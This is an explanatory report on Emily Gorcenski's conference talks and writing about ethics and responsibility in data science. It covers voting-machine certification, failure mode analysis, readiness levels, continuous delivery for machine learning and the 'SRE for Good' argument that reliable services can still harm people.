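# Emily Gorcenski's conference talks on ethics and responsibility in data science and machine learning

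## Gorcenski's work and the talks on record

Emily Gorcenski is a data scientist, engineer and activist with a background in computational mathematics. She has spoken at technology conferences since at least 2016. She became head of data at the German arm of Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, and tracked far-right violence in the United States through her project First Vigil. Her conference talks range from numerical methods and releasing software to overwork, voting machines and the harm that a well-run online service can do. The main source for most of them is an abstract in the conference programme, which describes what she planned to argue and may not match what she said.

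Data science uses statistics and programming to draw conclusions from data. Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program, the model, derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A deployed system is software or a model already in use, whose outputs affect real people. Present harm is damage that a deployed system is doing or has done. Speculative risk is damage that someone predicts from AI systems more capable than those that exist when the prediction is made. The source on speculative risk is Gorcenski's essay *Making God*, not a talk, and it discusses the "millenarianism" of AI and techno-futurism.

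### From engineering research to First Vigil

Gorcenski came to data science from engineering research. Her career has included aeronautical engineering and software for biomedical devices, according to Infoshare's speaker biography, *Emily Gorcenski*. The biography in USENIX's *SREcon17 Europe/Middle East/Africa Conference Program* (2017) adds plasma physics and biotechnology. She has also been principal investigator, the person responsible for a study's conduct, on several clinical research projects, according to O'Reilly's *Emily Gorcenski* (2019). None of these biographies lists the studies.

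At a panel in Berlin in 2022, Gorcenski recalled that early in her career she decided against a doctorate and found a private company that would hire her as a researcher. She wanted to be "doing something that nobody has done before", according to the automatic transcript in PyCon DE's *Career Panel*. By September 2017 she was working at Simple, an American online bank. In 2018 she was in Berlin, helping companies use their data "effectively and ethically", according to PyData's *Emily Gorcenski*. By May 2019 she was lead data scientist at Thoughtworks.

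Gorcenski has been an activist alongside this work. MiXiT, a French technology conference, introduces her in *Emily Gorcenski* (2019) as a survivor of the 2017 neo-Nazi attacks in Charlottesville, Virginia, and notes that Bitch Magazine named her one of the most influential feminists of 2018 for First Vigil. Political Research Associates' *Emily Gorcenski* lists both anti-fascism and "data and technology ethics" among the concerns of her activism. Some of her activism also involves data work. For another project, HowHateSleeps, she uses court records to study the daily lives of violent far-right actors, and she sits on the advisory board of Advancing Data Justice, a collaboration that includes the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. She has discussed the overlap between activism and data work on the technology podcast Greater Than Code, whose guest page, *Emily Gorcenski*, lists a June 2017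 episode on failure modes in software and in democracy and a June 2020 episode on how "hunting Nazis" involves data science.

The phrase "better technological citizenship" has recurred in Gorcenski's biographies for years. PyData's 2017 biography, *Emily Gorcenski*, describes her as "passionate about better technological citizenship" and interested in the cultural, regulatory and social factors in engineering design. Her website still uses nearly the same words. None of these sources defines the term. Between 2017 and 2018, PyData's biography added the word "activist" and the remark about using data ethically. Her PyData talks in those two years, however, were about other subjects.

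### Talks on ethics and politics

Gorcenski's most direct statement of what engineers owe the public comes from a joint talk with Liz Fong-Jones, then at Google. *SRE for Good* (Fong-Jones and Gorcenski, 2018) was addressed to people who work in site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping large online services available and working as specified. In the talk's abstract, they argue that a service which reliably harms people is not worth building or maintaining. USENIX, the computing association that runs the SREcon conferences, has posted video and audio.

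A year earlier at SREcon, Gorcenski had given "The Cult(Ure) of Strength", a talk about overwork in the technology industry, according to its abstract. She had spoken on the same subject in New York in December 2016, at an event run by AlterConf (2016), a travelling conference series for marginalised people in technology and games. The abstract for that talk, AlterConf's *The Cult(ure) of Strength* (2016), is worded similarly to the later one. Both versions are about ethics, but the people at risk are the industry's own workers, and she doesn't mention machine learning or the users of a deployed system in either abstract.

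The talk at View Source, Mozilla's conference for web developers, was more political. According to the abstract in View Source's *Emily Gorcenski*, her research into the testing of voting machines started her path into activism. She appears to have told the same story at AffectConf in *Voting Machines and a Road to Accidental Activism*. The source for that talk is a set of slides, with a warning near the front about Nazi and Ku Klux Klan imagery. In April 2019, Gorcenski joined a panel on white supremacy after Brexit at Queen Mary University in London. The panel was part of her work on extremism, and she mentions no link with engineering in her own note on it.

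Thoughtworks' *Executive thought leadership and networking event*, an invitation to a breakfast for executives in London, lists Gorcenski and her colleague Barton Friedland as opening a session on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). Thoughtworks promised guests recommendations for "responsible, people-centric and high-impact use" of the technology. The invitation gives the date as Tuesday 11 July without a year, but the weekday and subject point to 2023. The promise is weak evidence of what the speakers argued. Gorcenski's written work on generative AI is more specific. In one piece, she treats its governance as a problem of risk analysis and includes measures to reduce the risk to information security.

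### Talks on method

Her first PyData talk on record was a lesson in applied mathematics. Gorcenski, in *Polynomial Chaos*, presented a technique that rewrites an uncertain quantity with an awkward probability distribution as a sum of polynomials in a random variable with a familiar one, such as the uniform or the normal. In symbols:

X = c₀ + c₁φ₁(ξ) + c₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here X is the uncertain quantity, ξ is the familiar random variable, and the c's are fixed numbers. The φ's are polynomials that are orthogonal with respect to the distribution of ξ, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The Hermite polynomials have this property for the normal distribution and the Legendre polynomials for the uniform. Because of orthogonality, each coefficient can be calculated separately, as cₖ = E[Xφₖ(ξ)] / E[φₖ(ξ)²], where E stands for the average. The constant c₀ is the mean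 of X. The method needs X to have a finite second moment, which rules out distributions with extremely heavy tails.

Gorcenski writes in the abstract that the technique lets the analyst understand only "deterministic series coefficients" instead of random variables. She recommends it for systems that change over time and have uncertain parameters. The usual approach is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs, and she writes that the expansion needs far fewer runs. The technique can also help quantify uncertainty when the sample is small.

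Gorcenski mentions neither machine learning nor any effect on people in the 2017 abstract. Five years later she gave the talk again at Infoshare, a Polish technology conference (Gorcenski, 2022, *Polynomial Chaos*). The new abstract is almost identical, but she adds that the technique can generate synthetic data for testing data pipelines or assessing machine learning models. Someone might well assess a model for ethical reasons, but she does not make that argument in either abstract.

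Gorcenski's 2018 PyData Berlin talk covered how to judge the maturity of data science projects with technology readiness levels, NASA's nine-step scale for how close a technology is to proven use. At Strata, a data conference in London, she and her Thoughtworks colleague Arif Wider spoke about continuous delivery for machine learning, which means releasing models in small, tested, reversible steps through an automated process. Her full-day masterclass with Em Grasmeder at GOTO Amsterdam, a software conference, was on the same subject. GOTO's *Emily Gorcenski* lists the masterclass for both 2019 and 2020.

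Neither of Gorcenski's PyData talks was a keynote on bias. *PyData Berlin 2018* (2018), PyVideo's list of recordings, labels that year's keynotes, including one on fairness and diversity in online social systems, and places her talk among the ordinary sessions. PyData Berlin held an ethics panel in 2017 with discrimination in language models and court sentencing on its agenda, but *Ethics in Machine Learning Panel* announces six speakers (Pieters, Rosa and colleagues), and Gorcenski is not among them.

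Two other talks are about data mesh, a way of organising a company's data in which each business team looks after its own data and offers it to the others as a product. Gorcenski's abstract for *From Data to Decision* presents data mesh as a way to make decisions "better, faster, and at scale". In the Thoughtworks webinar *Data Platform in a mesh architecture*, Gorcenski and Zhamak Dehghani set out to explain how a shared platform can reduce the work of the teams that produce the data. Neither description addresses who bears the consequences of the faster decisions.

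### The careers panel, MiXiT and GOTO Night

The careers panel is the only appearance with a transcript of Gorcenski's spoken words. She writes that her colleague Katharine Jarmul, who had been on the 2017 ethics panel, invited her to join the careers panel. *Career Panel* (Jarmul, Guzzo and colleagues, 2022) was planned as a comparison of academia with industry and of employment with freelancing. Bohle gave the talk *Come as you are* (2022) at the same conference, which ran from 11 to 13 April. The transcript labels speakers by number, but the moderator calls on Gorcenski by name before her answers, so there is little doubt which answers are hers.

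When asked what sets a consultant apart, she said that most of the freelancers she saw at her clients were extra hands, while companies bring in consultants "for change". A company usually has a reason for not having changed already, such as fear of uncertainty or unwillingness to take risks. A consultant therefore needs to be very confident that the advice is right, which takes a lot of preparation, and be able to teach it to others. Her answer describes a demanding professional duty to the client, but does not mention people outside the company who might be affected by the results.

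MiXiT's organisers name no talk on Gorcenski's speaker page, though the conference would have been a natural place for her to discuss ethics and responsibility. It bills itself as a conference for ethics and diversity in technology, and Anne-Laure (2018), in *MiXiT, 9th edition*, announced ethics as a common thread for 2019, as it had been the year before. That theme doesn't establish what Gorcenski said there. For GOTO Night, GOTO gives only the name of the event and hers. Gorcenski published a companion essay for "Quality in the Consumer IoT", on internet-connected consumer products, with a warning that it discusses illness and death, but the warning alone doesn't establish what she argued.

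### The talks by date

PyVideo's *Emily Gorcenski* lists recordings of three appearances: the two PyData talks and the careers panel. Undated events come last.

| Date | Event and city | Title | Kind of source | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2016 | IoT Fuse, Minneapolis | Quality in the Consumer IoT | Companion essay by Gorcenski | Unclear |
| 10 December 2016 | AlterConf, New York | The Cult(ure) of Strength | Abstract from AlterConf | Ethics, at work |
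| 2017 | PyData Berlin | Polynomial Chaos | Abstract by Gorcenski; recording | Method |
| 1 September 2017 | SREcon Europe, Dublin | The Cult(Ure) of Strength | Abstract and media from USENIX | Ethics, at work |
| 2017 | View Source, London | From Voting Machines to Discord | Abstract from View Source | Politics and technology |
| 2018 | PyData Berlin | Going Full Stack with Data Science | Programme entry from PyData; recording | Method |
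| 31 August 2018 | SREcon Europe, Düsseldorf | SRE for Good, with Liz Fong-Jones | Abstract by Fong-Jones and Gorcenski; recording | Ethics, towards the public |
| 24 April 2019 | Mile End Institute, London | Facing White Supremacy After Brexit (panel) | Note by Gorcenski | Politics |
| 1 May 2019 | Strata, London | Session on continuous delivery for AI, with Arif Wider | Short abstract from O'Reilly | Method |
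| 23–24 May 2019 | MiXiT, Lyon | Not named | Biography from MiXiT | Unclear |
| 2019 and 2020 | GOTO Amsterdam | Continuous Intelligence (masterclass) | Listing from GOTO | Method |
| 11–13 April 2022 | PyConDE & PyData Berlin | Career Panel | Recording; transcript from PyCon DE | Careers |
| 7 October 2022 | Infoshare, Poland | Polynomial Chaos | Abstract by Gorcenski | Method |
| 11 July, probably 2023 | Thoughtworks breakfast, London | Session on generative AI | Invitation from Thoughtworks | Business use, including responsible use |
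| Undated | AffectConf | Voting Machines and a Road to Accidental Activism | Slides by Gorcenski | Politics and technology |
| Undated | GOTO Night | Not named | Listing from GOTO | Unclear |
| Undated | Women in Data and AI | From Data to Decision | Abstract by Gorcenski | Method |
| Undated | Thoughtworks webinar | Data Platform in a mesh architecture | Abstract by Gorcenski and Dehghani | Method |

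## Testing systems before people depend on them

Gorcenski's 2017 View Source talk, *From Voting Machines to Discord*, started from a complaint about testing. In the abstract, she writes that voting machine certification, in which a laboratory checks a type of machine against a published standard, "is only tested against ~100 ballots". She cites no source there for the figure. If it were right, it would be alarming, because 100 ballots can expose little more than a gross fault in a counting machine.

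### What 100 faultless ballots prove

A short illustrative calculation, not Gorcenski's own, shows how little a test of 100 ballots can establish about a machine's accuracy. Suppose the machine misreads each ballot with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it reads all 100 correctly is then (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. A machine that misreads one ballot in 100 on average would pass with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

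The same calculation can also give an upper bound on the error rate. After 100 trials without an error, the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, or about 3%. In a county where 50,000 people vote, that rate would mean 1,500 misread ballots. For larger tests, the upper bound after n trials without an error is roughly 3/n.

The federal accuracy test is far larger than a test of 100 ballots. The Election Assistance Commission, which runs the national certification programme, adopted its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines in December 2005 as the basis for certification tests. The guidelines set the maximum error rate in testing at one in 500,000 ballot positions, the places on a ballot where a voter can make a mark. The manufacturer ES&S states that its certified systems must read 1.5 million consecutive positions without an error.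 ES&S has a commercial interest in this claim, but its figure is consistent with the guidelines, because by the shortcut, 1.5 million readings without an error put the upper bound on the error rate at one in 500,000.

If a ballot has 50 positions, testing 1.5 million positions takes 30,000 ballots, and 100 ballots cover only 5,000 positions. Gorcenski's figure therefore can't describe the accuracy test. It might describe a functional test, in which testers mark a small set of ballots in different ways to check that the machine handles each case. It also resembles the short check that local officials run before an election, which is not part of certification. The claim in the abstract is wrong as a description of certification as a whole. The guidelines have changed since her talk, and ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* gives version 2.0 as the latest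 that the EAC had adopted by October 2026.

### Faults that more ballots may not reveal

Gorcenski argues the point better in her written work on voting machines than with the figure in the abstract. After the 2016 election, she collected the public test reports on certified systems in *voting-machines*, a GitHub repository. Her notes there include a few lines of invented code for a rigged machine. The code counts each vote for a candidate called Smith once until the machine has recorded more than 1,000 votes, then counts each one twice.

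Errors like these are not independent, so the calculation above does not apply to them. If the machine counts the first 1,000 votes correctly and gets every later vote for Smith wrong, a test of 100 ballots will always miss the fault. Bond's *Electronic voting machines are broken*, an interview with Gorcenski for the news site the Daily Dot, makes this point about a hypothetical 100-vote test, but in the interviewer's words.

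Running 30,000 ballots through a single machine would probably expose this bug, as long as some of the later ballots had votes for Smith. But a dishonest programmer could choose a different trigger, such as the date of the election, and then someone would have to read the code, because no number of ballots in the laboratory would help.

Gorcenski mainly complained that the reviewers who did read the code were looking for the wrong things. They mostly checked style, such as line length and indentation, and mostly used automated tools. Style affects how easily people can read a program but not what it does, so the double-counting code could pass. The EAC encouraged the use of such tools to make certification cheaper and faster. Its *ENewsletter June 2012* (2012) announced support for automated checks of coding conventions "whenever possible".

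She goes too far when she writes that the certification programme "effectively only looks at code style". Her table of 31 certified systems summarises only the source code part of each test report, and even so it includes exceptions to her claim. For one system, certified in 2009, the laboratory reviewed only 3% of the code but concentrated on the functions that handle votes, audits and reporting. For another, it ran functional tests after an anomaly. Most of the entries still support her. Several describe little more than a comparison with a style guide, and in one case the laboratory considered software testing unnecessary.

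The laboratories do not promise that a voting machine that passes their tests is reliable. National Technical Systems, which tested 26 of the 31 systems, says at the start of its *Test Report of EAC 2005 VVSG Certification Testing* (2017) that it does not claim its testing "fully demonstrates" reliability or any other characteristic. The disclaimer is probably there for legal reasons, but it is also correct. Many machines didn't need to pass at all, because 16 states, by Gorcenski's count, did not require federal testing or certification.

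Gorcenski told Bond that certification of voting machines should include an analysis of every path through the code that handles votes, and a security review with an expiry date. She also wanted manufacturers to face civil and criminal penalties if they wilfully left vulnerabilities in place, and compared this with the liability of companies that knowingly leave a critical bug in a medical device. But she thought the existing rules were partly to blame for the bugs. Engineers were leaving known faults alone because a repair would mean certifying the machine again, so she asked for a cheaper route for minor changes.

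Two of her other proposals, paper ballots and random audits, do not depend on finding the fault in advance. The *DEF CON 27 Voting Village Report*, by security researchers who examine voting equipment, recommends audits that compare a sample of paper ballots with the machine's record of them. According to the report, such an audit can establish the correct outcome even if the machines are compromised. That makes it a stronger safeguard against the Smith bug than any test before the election, but it requires paper ballots that voters have marked or checked.

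### Listing failures in advance

Gorcenski returned to voting software in June 2017, in episode 37 of the podcast Greater Than Code. The show notes, *Failure Mode with Emily Gorcenski*, list the subjects and their starting times but not her arguments. About twelve minutes covered "failure modes in democracy" and voting machine software. For an earlier segment on ethical debates in data science, the notes give three references: Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, about the damage that algorithms do to the people they score; the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults led to massive overdoses in the 1980s; and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The Therac-25 seems to have mattered to her argument about voting machines too, since she put a picture of it near the start of her AffectConf slides that September. At the end of the episode, one of the hosts singled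 out the idea of considering all the ways something can fail.

FMEA is a systematic way of doing that. Engineers developed it for physical products, but it works for software as well:

1. The team divides the system into parts or functions and lists the ways in which each could fail. Gorcenski's notes on voting machines contain the beginnings of such a list: software can change a vote, count it twice or lose it.
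2. For each failure, the team writes down the effect, the likely cause and whatever controls already exist.
3. The team gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, and occurrence measures how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection runs the other way from what its name suggests: 10 means that the controls will almost certainly miss the failure.
4. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.
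5. The team works on the failures with the highest numbers, then scores them again.

In an example that is not Gorcenski's, a bank uses a model that freezes accounts when it predicts fraud. The model might freeze an honest customer's account after a change in spending, such as a trip abroad, leaving the customer unable to pay the rent. The team scores this failure at 8 for severity and 4 for occurrence. It scores detection at 7 because the bank learns of a mistake only when a customer manages to reach the right department. The risk priority number is 8 × 4 × 7 = 224.

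The bank then sets up an appeals process in which staff review each case the same day. The bank now discovers most wrongful freezes before the rent is due, so the detection score falls to 2 and the product to 64. But the model still freezes as many honest customers' accounts as before, and a customer who doesn't know about the appeals process, or can't use it, is no better off.

The standard objection to FMEA is that multiplying its scores has no sound meaning. The scores are ordinal, so they put outcomes in order, but a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4. The product can therefore rank a rare catastrophe below a frequent nuisance. Suppose a fault in the same model could lock every customer out at once. If it scores 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 6 for detection, the product is 60. A bug that sends customers the same text message twice might score 2 × 10 × 4 = 80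 and rank higher.

The ranking also depends on arbitrary labels. If the top step of the severity scale were labeled 15 instead of 10, the steps would stay in the same order, but the lockout would score 90 and rank above the text messages. A common precaution is to review every high-severity failure, whatever its product. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the product in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight. The objection applies to the arithmetic more than to the method, because a team that skipped the multiplication would still benefit from asking what happens to a customer whose account the bank has frozen by mistake.

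### Technology readiness levels for data science

A voting machine has a finished design to test, but a data science team often starts without knowing whether what it hopes to build is possible. Gorcenski's 2018 talk at PyData Berlin was about managing that uncertainty with technology readiness levels (TRLs), which NASA began to develop in the 1970s. The table paraphrases the nine levels. Its right-hand column, which applies them to the invented fraud model, is this report's illustration, not Gorcenski's.

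| Level | What the technology has reached | The fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles | Analysts notice that thieves spend differently from cardholders |
| 2 | They have described a possible use | The team proposes to flag unusual spending automatically |
| 3 | An experiment supports the concept | A rough model finds known fraud in one old dataset |
| 4 | The components work in a laboratory | The model and the code that prepares its data run on stored payments |
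| 5 | The components work in realistic conditions | They also cope with recent, untidy data |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | A prototype runs in a copy of the payment system |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real setting | The prototype scores live payments but freezes nothing |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests | The full service, with its appeals process, passes the bank's checks |
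| 9 | The finished system has proved itself in use | The service has handled real accounts for months |

In the abstract for *Going Full Stack with Data Science*, Gorcenski writes that web developers rarely use technology readiness levels (TRLs) because most of their projects start well above the level of basic research. Data science takes them back down the scale, since somebody has to find out what the data show before anyone can build a feature on them. This work is hard to fit into a schedule of constant small releases. Gorcenski proposes using the scale to set realistic expectations, track progress, and identify the strengths and weaknesses of individual scientists. By "full stack" she means that data science should cover everything from exploring data to shipping features, with data scientists working alongside engineers, testers, designers and customer relations staff.

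All of this is about running a team well, and her abstract doesn't mention harm to users, but the scale could still protect them. A manager who sees an impressive demonstration at level 3 may want to launch the product next month, and a shared scale gives the data scientist a simple way to explain how much work remains. The scale would not have settled the argument over voting machines, because most people would rate a certified machine in regular use at level 8 or 9, even with the Smith bug.

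TRLs have a further weakness when the technology is a model. A spacecraft part that has flown successfully will probably work on the next flight if the conditions are similar. But a fraud model can get worse without anyone changing it, because criminals change their methods and customers change their habits, so a model rated level 9 may not stay at that level. Data quality also varies, and *Machine Learning and Data Readiness Levels* proposes a separate set of levels for monitoring it.

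### Continuous delivery for machine learning

In the abstract for their Strata talk, Wider and Gorcenski (2019) write that moving a model from research into production is difficult and that maintaining it as the data change is harder still. Continuous delivery already let software engineers release changes within hours or days instead of weeks or months. Wider and Gorcenski argue that data scientists can't simply copy the practice, because they explore whole sets of hypotheses at once, while software engineers tend to work more linearly. The two speakers promised to present case studies and explain how they had adapted the tools.

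Four months later, *Continuous Delivery for Machine Learning* (Sato, Wider and Windheuser, 2019) described the method in detail. Gorcenski is not an author, but the article refers readers to her for more on tracking dataset versions. It is good evidence of how her colleagues worked, but only indirect evidence of what she said at Strata.

A machine learning system can change in its code, its model or its data, so the team records versions of all three and can reproduce any earlier state. Automated tests then check each candidate for release. Some check that the incoming data have the expected form and that values fall within a sensible range. Others check that the model still works with the software around it, or that its error rate stays below a set limit. Somebody has to choose that limit, and the choice matters as much as the test. In a demonstration program that forecasts grocery sales,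 the test blocks any model with a normalised error rate above 80%, a very lenient limit chosen to show the mechanism.

Sato and colleagues also recommend comparing a model's performance across groups, for example by race, gender or region, since a good average can hide poor results for a minority. They would keep some manual stages, where a person reviews the evidence and decides whether to release the model. A new model can first run as a "shadow", which receives the same live data as the current model, but nobody acts on its output. If a released model performs badly, the team rolls back to the previous version.

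These precautions would prevent many bad releases at the invented bank, but they have limits. Because a shadow model doesn't freeze accounts, the bank can compare its predictions with the old model's but can't see how customers would cope with its mistakes. Rolling back a bad release restores the software, but customers who missed rent because of it would still owe the money.

The article uses a bank's fraud model to explain one difficulty of monitoring after release. If the bank blocks every payment the model flags, it never finds out which of those payments were honest. It can then train the model only on the payments it allowed, which contain less and less fraud, so the model will get worse. Sato and colleagues suggest overriding the model at random in some cases, so that the bank lets through some payments it suspects are fraudulent and learns whether they were.

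Continuous delivery is also relevant to Gorcenski's complaint that manufacturers left bugs in voting machines to avoid recertifying them. When tests are automatic and releases are small, a repair takes little work, so manufacturers have less reason to delay it. But speed alone would not reassure voters, and Gorcenski also wanted stricter review.

### Well-tested systems with an unjust purpose

These methods are good at catching releases that nobody has tested or can undo. They compare a system with what its owners want from it, so they can fail when the owners want the wrong thing.

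Suppose the bank quietly uses "fraud" freezes to drive away customers who earn it little money. The model could predict very accurately which customers are unprofitable and reach level 9. The team could release each version in small steps and roll back any that performed badly. In an FMEA, the team would even count leaving an unprofitable customer alone as a failure. The severity score depends on whose losses the team has in mind, so a wrongful freeze that scores 8 from the customer's side might score 2 from the bank's.

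The comparison across groups comes closest to exposing the scheme, because it would show that freezes fall mainly on people with low incomes. But someone would have to make that comparison and treat the result as a fault, and the managers at this bank would see it as proof that the model worked.

O'Neil mostly criticises algorithms for problems of this kind. In the introduction to SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On (with Dr. Cathy O'Neil)*, the host summarises her view that an algorithm is terrifying because it is secret and unaccountable and people can't opt out of it, not because its mathematics is complex. The bank's model could have all of those faults and still pass every test in this section. An engineer could object only at the manual stage before release, but continuous delivery provides no grounds for refusing a model that works as its owners intended.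 Fong-Jones and Gorcenski offered such grounds in *SRE for Good*.

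## Engineers' responsibility for reliable services that cause harm

The argument of *SRE for Good* begins with the service level objective (SLO), a numerical target for how well a service must perform. A team chooses a measure, such as the share of time the service is available, and promises a level, such as 99.9% over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget, which in this case allows about 43 minutes of downtime. The team can release new features while some of the budget remains. Once it runs out, many teams stop releasing and work on reliability instead. In *Intro to SRE*, a list of her talks, Fong-Jones calls SLOs and error budgets "the cornerstone" of the field.

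### The argument of "SRE for Good"

In the abstract, Fong-Jones and Gorcenski write that an engineer's job "does not stop purely with adherence" to these targets. They argue that a service is not worth building or maintaining if it reliably harms people, makes injustice worse or excludes marginalised groups. Because technology can change the world for good or ill, they believe engineers "of all kinds" share a duty to make sure their work serves the public. They conclude that engineers can use the methods of SRE to press for justice in their products and their industry.

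In USENIX's *SREcon17 Europe/Middle East/Africa Program* (2017), the abstract for an introductory session gives the purpose of an SRE team as keeping its services "up, reliable, performant and efficient". A service can be all of these while doing something terrible. Fong-Jones and Gorcenski (2020) include an extreme example about ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, in *Organizing for Your Ethical Principles*, the slides for a later joint talk. Its caption is "ICE Software always recommends DETAIN". Such software would be easy to keep reliable because it gives the same answer about everyone.

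The claim that harmful services are not worth running is too strong for a service that helps most people and harms some. If a benefits service pays 7,000 people correctly and wrongly refuses 200, the sensible response is to fix it, because switching it off would leave all of them without money. Whether it was worth building depends on the alternative, since a paper process might have wrongly refused more people. The abstract contains no test for how much harm is too much, so the claim applies best to services whose main effect or purpose is harm.

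*Intersections Between Operations and Social Activism*, an O'Reilly book chapter that Fong-Jones and Gorcenski later adapted for their 2020 talk, has a longer version of the passage on the duty to the public, in which engineers' work must also not "diminish quality of life, diminish privacy, or harm the environment". The wording matches a code of ethics that two professional bodies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, wrote for software engineers in the 1990s. Under that code, an engineer should approve software only if it meets its specifications and causes none of these harms.

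Fong-Jones defended the duty by analogy in *Ethical engineering on the path to excellent systems with Liz Fong-Jones* (2019), a podcast interview. She said that mechanical engineers have a duty not to cause harm with the structures they build, and that people who call themselves software engineers should accept the same responsibility. An engineer who signs off a bridge usually holds a licence, and the builder can't go ahead without the signature. The analogy supports the duty, but most software engineers have no such veto and so have little power to carry it out.

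It is hard to say which of these ideas were Gorcenski's. Fong-Jones had spoken alone on employee activism two months before SREcon. Fong-Jones (2018), in *Organizing for Your Ethical Principles*, already listed "machine learning bias" as an ethical problem with products, a subject the SREcon abstract doesn't mention. However, Fong-Jones names Gorcenski in her list of talks as co-developer of the one on serving the public good.

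### A benefits service that meets its target

Suppose a government department takes applications for housing benefit through a website with a 99.9% availability target. In 30 days, 10,000 people apply and the site is down for 20 minutes, which uses less than half of its error budget. A model correctly approves 7,000 applications and refuses 3,000, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 people are 2% of all applicants.

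The refusals these 200 people received don't count against the SLO, because a refusal is a valid response. The site was up, the model ran, and the applicant saw a decision within seconds. Raising the target to 99.99% would cut the permitted downtime to about four minutes, but all 200 would still be without their money. Some reliability engineers want better indicators. At SREcon in 2017, according to USENIX, Perry Statham of IBM planned to show how to choose ones that "reflect user happiness". Such indicators would help with a slow website, but they wouldn't distinguish wrongful refusals from correct ones, because people are unhappy with both.

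To count wrong refusals, the department needs correct decisions to compare with the model's. Caseworkers could take a random sample of refused applications and decide each one again without seeing the model's answer. In a sample of 300, they would find about 20 mistakes, and the department could then say with 95% confidence that between about 120 and 280 of the 3,000 refusals were wrong. Counting successful appeals would miss the people who were wrongly refused but didn't appeal. If only 40 of the 200 wrongly refused people appealed, the department would estimate an error rate of 0.4% of applicants instead of 2%.

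The department also has to choose what to divide the number of mistakes by. The 200 mistakes are 2% of applicants, 2.8% of the 7,200 people who qualify and 6.7% of refusals. The 2.8% matters most to applicants who qualify, because it is their chance of losing the money by mistake.

Even that average can hide large differences between groups. If 1,000 applicants have no fixed address and 120 of the mistakes fall on them, the system wrongly refuses 12% of that group and 0.9% of everyone else. People who gave up because the form doesn't work with a screen reader are not among the 10,000. Fong-Jones and Gorcenski's abstract is about exclusion as well as harm, so it covers these people too, but the department would have to look for them.

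An SLO of 99.9% correct decisions would allow ten wrong refusals per 10,000 applicants as an error budget. Such a budget makes sense for downtime, because most people can try again an hour later, but a family that loses its housing benefit may lose its home. The department would therefore need to find and repay the people it had wrongly refused, even in a month when it met the target. It would also need to agree in advance who can stop the model when the rate of wrong refusals is too high. Error budgets work because a team can halt releases when the budget runs out. Without a similar power over refusals, the engineers could track the errors, but the same 200 people would still be without money.

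### What activists can borrow from SRE

The SREcon abstract mentions parallels between SRE and social activism without naming them, but the book chapter and the 2020 slides are more specific. According to O'Reilly, the parallels start from ordinary operations work: reviewing designs early, measuring, managing incidents and writing postmortems (reports on what went wrong). The chapter's headings, listed in the contents of Blank-Edelman's *Seeking SRE*, follow a protest through the same stages as an outage, from planning and organising to crisis response, then to making sense of events afterwards and turning action into lasting change.

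Some SRE methods transfer easily to preventing harm. SRE teams hold blameless retrospectives, in which they look for the conditions that led to a failure rather than for someone to blame. In the 2020 slides, Fong-Jones and Gorcenski recommend asking "What did you think was happening?" instead of "Why did you do that?" At the benefits office, the first question might reveal that a developer treated a missing postcode as a sign of fraud because nobody had mentioned applicants without an address. Fong-Jones and Gorcenski also advise engineers to think in advance about misuse by the police or an abusive partner, and to delete data they no longer need.

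Fong-Jones described a related exercise, the pre-mortem, in *Ethical engineering on the path to excellent systems with Liz Fong-Jones*. The team imagines that its product has launched and the news is calling it a disaster, then asks why. The exercise is similar to failure mode and effects analysis, but looser. She also wanted engineers to ask who uses their work indirectly. Her example was Clarifai, an image recognition company whose engineers, she said, did not know that the Pentagon was using their work.

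The parallel doesn't hold when people disagree about whether anything has failed. Everyone at a company wants an outage to end, so a blameless review can assume a common goal. A department under pressure to cut spending may not mind 200 wrong refusals, and asking its managers what they thought was happening won't change that. The 2020 slides allow for such conflicts. They begin with building networks of colleagues and persuading decision-makers, then move on to petitions, the press, regulators and strikes if that fails.

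### Who makes the sacrifice

Adopting these methods is a burden, and Gorcenski had already spoken about who tends to bear it. In the SREcon abstract for "The Cult(Ure) of Strength" (2017), she argues that the technology industry values strength "to the point of caricature" and so produces overwork. This falls hardest on people who are told too often, because of their identities or job descriptions, to "take one for the team". The 2016 AlterConf abstract mentions only people who face one or more forms of marginalisation. Adding job descriptions suited the SREcon audience of site reliability engineers, many of whom take turns answering alarms at night.

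The criticism also applies to activism at work. If the engineers who object to a harmful product mostly belong to the groups it harms, the duty to the public requires another sacrifice from the same people. Fong-Jones and Gorcenski seem to have recognized this danger. In their 2020 slides, they recount that white supremacists had targeted them both, then write, "We're tired and need your help."

### Whether practitioners can carry the duty

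Drawing on interviews with data scientists, Barocas and boyd (2017) argue in *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice* that practitioners already think about their responsibility, though appeals to it might suggest otherwise. The interviewees made moral judgements all the time, for instance when they asked whether a dataset covered everyone it should or what error rate they could defend. But they didn't call this ethics, and when the interviewers raised the word, many said "this is not my area".

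If Barocas and boyd are right, further appeals to engineers will achieve little. The person who built the benefits model may have worried about the 2% for weeks. Barocas and boyd also point out that careful people can face conflicts between values. Their main example is a risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used for defendants. Data scientists working with ProPublica, a news organisation, found that black defendants who did not reoffend were twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The company that made the score replied that it was equally accurate for both groups. Later research showed that a score usually can't meet both standards of fairness at once.

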